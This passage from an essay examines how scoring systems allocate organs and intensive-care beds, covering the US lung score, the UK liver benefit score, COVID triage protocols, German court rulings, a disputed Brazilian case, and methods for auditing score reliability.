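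Kidneys don't yet have a score of this kind. The network was developing one when HRSA paused all new work on such policies (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). Lynch says in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (2025) that the main reason was a shortage of money and staff for more urgent problems. To resume, the network would have to submit a plan to reduce skipping in lung transplants and another to monitor the next organ to be given a score. In January 2026, HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) still described the work as paused until the network had dealt with skipping. Meanwhile, the agency was reviewing a draft procedure for placing kidneys that hospitals are reluctant to accept.

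### Wrong predictions and wrong weights

A score can disadvantage a group of patients because it mispredicts their outcomes or because it gives too little weight to something that matters. Better data can correct the predictions, but data cannot show how much weight a child's claim should get.

NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the UK's Transplant Benefit Score for livers in 2018. The score estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with the available liver and without it, and ranks patients by the difference. Critics found that it disadvantaged younger patients, who tended to rank low even when they were very ill.

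Suppose every prediction for two patients is exactly right:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next 5 without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Years lived in the next 5 with one | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| **Benefit over 5 years** | **1.7** | **2.5** |
| Years lived in the next 20 without a transplant | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Years lived in the next 20 with one | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| **Benefit over 20 years** | **13.0** | **8.5** |

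The older patient ranks first when benefit is counted over five years, and the younger one when it is counted over 20. A five-year limit ignores anything that happens later, which favours people who have less time to gain. If that is the problem, improving the five-year predictions won't solve it. Better predictions would help if the model had overestimated how long the 30-year-old would live without a transplant. If the true figure were one year instead of three, the five-year benefit would be 3.7 years and the younger patient would rank first. Doctors could find such an error by comparing forecasts with deaths.

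A short limit is defensible because predictions usually become less certain further ahead. The American lung committee first planned to count only one year after a transplant. It extended this to five years after people complained that one year was too short and an analysis found that five-year predictions were about as reliable.

The trouble with blood type O involved both kinds of mistake. The simulations had wrongly predicted the effect of the new rules, so the network changed the points. This required a value judgment, because the data showed that type O patients were at a disadvantage but not how much disadvantage was acceptable.

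### Rationing intensive care

Intensive care leaves less time for scoring, because a patient who needs a ventilator may die within hours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American hospitals and states wrote protocols for a shortage. An influential model from the University of Pittsburgh gave patients one to four points for how badly their organs were failing, and added points if other illnesses were likely to shorten their lives. Patients with fewer points came first. If patients tied, those at an earlier stage of life came first, and a lottery settled any remaining ties.

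A scale with so few values makes ties common. If 20 patients need ventilators and there are only eight possible scores, some must tie, so the tie-break is a secondary criterion that decides many cases. The lung score makes ties rare by using four decimal places, and breaks any that remain by time on the waiting list. But one ten-thousandth of a point is equivalent to about 11 minutes of expected survival after a transplant, and no doctor can predict survival that precisely. The coarse scale better reflects how much doctors know, though the fine one leaves less room for prejudice or favouritism in choosing between patients who are nearly equal.

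In December 2021, in the first of its two rulings on triage, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short. The judges were concerned that doctors might mistake a disability for a poor chance of survival, which would be an error of prediction. They did not object to comparing patients' chances of surviving the current illness.

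Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chances of survival. It ruled out using age, disability or expected quality of life, and barred doctors from withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another with better chances. Doctors challenged the law, and the court struck it down in a decision published in November 2025. It held that the rules restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to make them.

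Neither decision extends the aviation security judgment to ban all comparison. A hospital that gives its last ventilator to the patient more likely to survive isn't killing the other patient as a means of saving someone. The 2025 decision was based on which parliament may write the rule, so it does not settle what a lawful rule would contain.

A Brazilian case shows how hard it can be to judge a score from outside. IBTimes UK, citing the Brazilian outlet MG1, reports that Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, died in 2026 after being admitted to a small hospital in the state of Minas Gerais with complications from gallstones. Her family says she waited five days for an intensive care bed, even though they went to court to speed up the transfer. They blame Core-MG, a state bed-allocation system that began operating on 19 May.

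Her twin sister Sâmela, also the family's lawyer, alleges that the system scored her at 6.8 when her condition warranted a 10, and wouldn't accept a higher score. Patients scored at 6.9 or 8 could therefore go ahead of her. Sâmela also says that doctors had lost the power to decide how ill a patient was. The state health department replies that transfers depend on finding a vacancy that meets the patient's medical needs, and that Core-MG hasn't fundamentally changed how transfers work.

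If no suitable bed was free during those five days, a higher score would not have saved her. If beds went to people with higher scores, investigators would need to know whether the system had out-of-date test results, misjudged her risk, or gave too little weight to something her doctors could see. Records of every vacancy and the scores of the patients waiting for it could settle much of this. The published accounts don't include these records, so the allegation remains unproven.

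### Time, appeals and revision

The American lung system is meant to prevent the problem the family complained about, that nobody could correct the score. A hospital can ask a review board for an exception if a patient's score doesn't reflect their condition. Under the 2021 plan, nine reviewers consider each request, none of them from the patient's own hospital, and the board has five days to decide. An exception can change the points for any factor but distance. Under the earlier rules, between 2005 and 2021, hospitals appealed against 60 refusals and won 24 times, which suggests that appeals were more than a formality.

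The pedestrians on paths A and B have no such chance. The vehicle estimates their risks and acts within a second, so the lone pedestrian can't point out a sensor error. A lung patient can also look up the weights, calculate their own score and object to a proposed change. Manufacturers could let the public do the same with a planner's weights, but they could not offer an appeal before a crash.

People seem to want this kind of supervision. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, 13 of 20 participants thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight. Oversight has a risk too, as the skipped patients show, because people who can depart from a list to correct its mistakes can also depart from it for convenience.

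Revising the scores also has drawbacks. The network deserves credit for correcting the points for blood type within seven months, but in 2026 it reduced the same points again, along with most others, to deal with a different problem.

### What evidence would show that a score is reliable

Auditors could test whether the same case gets the same score by sending one set of medical records to several hospitals and comparing the results. The formula always gives the same total for the same inputs, but staff may differ on inputs such as how much help a patient needs with daily life. Auditors should also check how often the top-ranked patient got the first offer, because a consistent score does little good if people ignore it in, say, a fifth of cases.

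A defensible rule needs accurate predictions, which researchers can check against what happened. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that Grace Lyden and colleagues tested a new measure of urgency on heart patients whose records they had not used to build it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.807 at predicting which patients would die sooner, against 0.693 for the current system. The patients it prioritized had a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% for those the current system prioritized. This is strong evidence that the new measure identifies sicker patients, but it doesn't show how much weight urgency should get relative to survival after a transplant. To decide that, a network needs reasons it can state publicly and a fair procedure for choosing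 the weights. The lung committee's two years of consultation before 2021 meet this standard much better than the emergency vote in 2025.

Dependence on arbitrary weights is easy to measure but seldom reported. A network could rerun a year of past matches with every set of weights its experts consider defensible, and count how often the patient in first place changed. The 16-year-old would stay ahead of the 69-year-old even with no points for being under 18. But the patients at 400 and 1,000 miles switched places when the network changed its formula, even though neither patient had changed. The network would learn from the count how many patients' places depended on its choice of weights, and if there were few, the exact weights would hardly matter.

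The time it takes to place an organ and the number of organs that go to waste determine whether a score gives an answer in time. OPTN plans to track unused lungs, skipped patients, and the number of different hospitals among the first 10, 25 and 50 names on each list. It will also track deaths on the waiting list by age, blood type and diagnosis. If skipping falls but more patients die waiting, faster offers will have harmed the patients whom the old weights protected.
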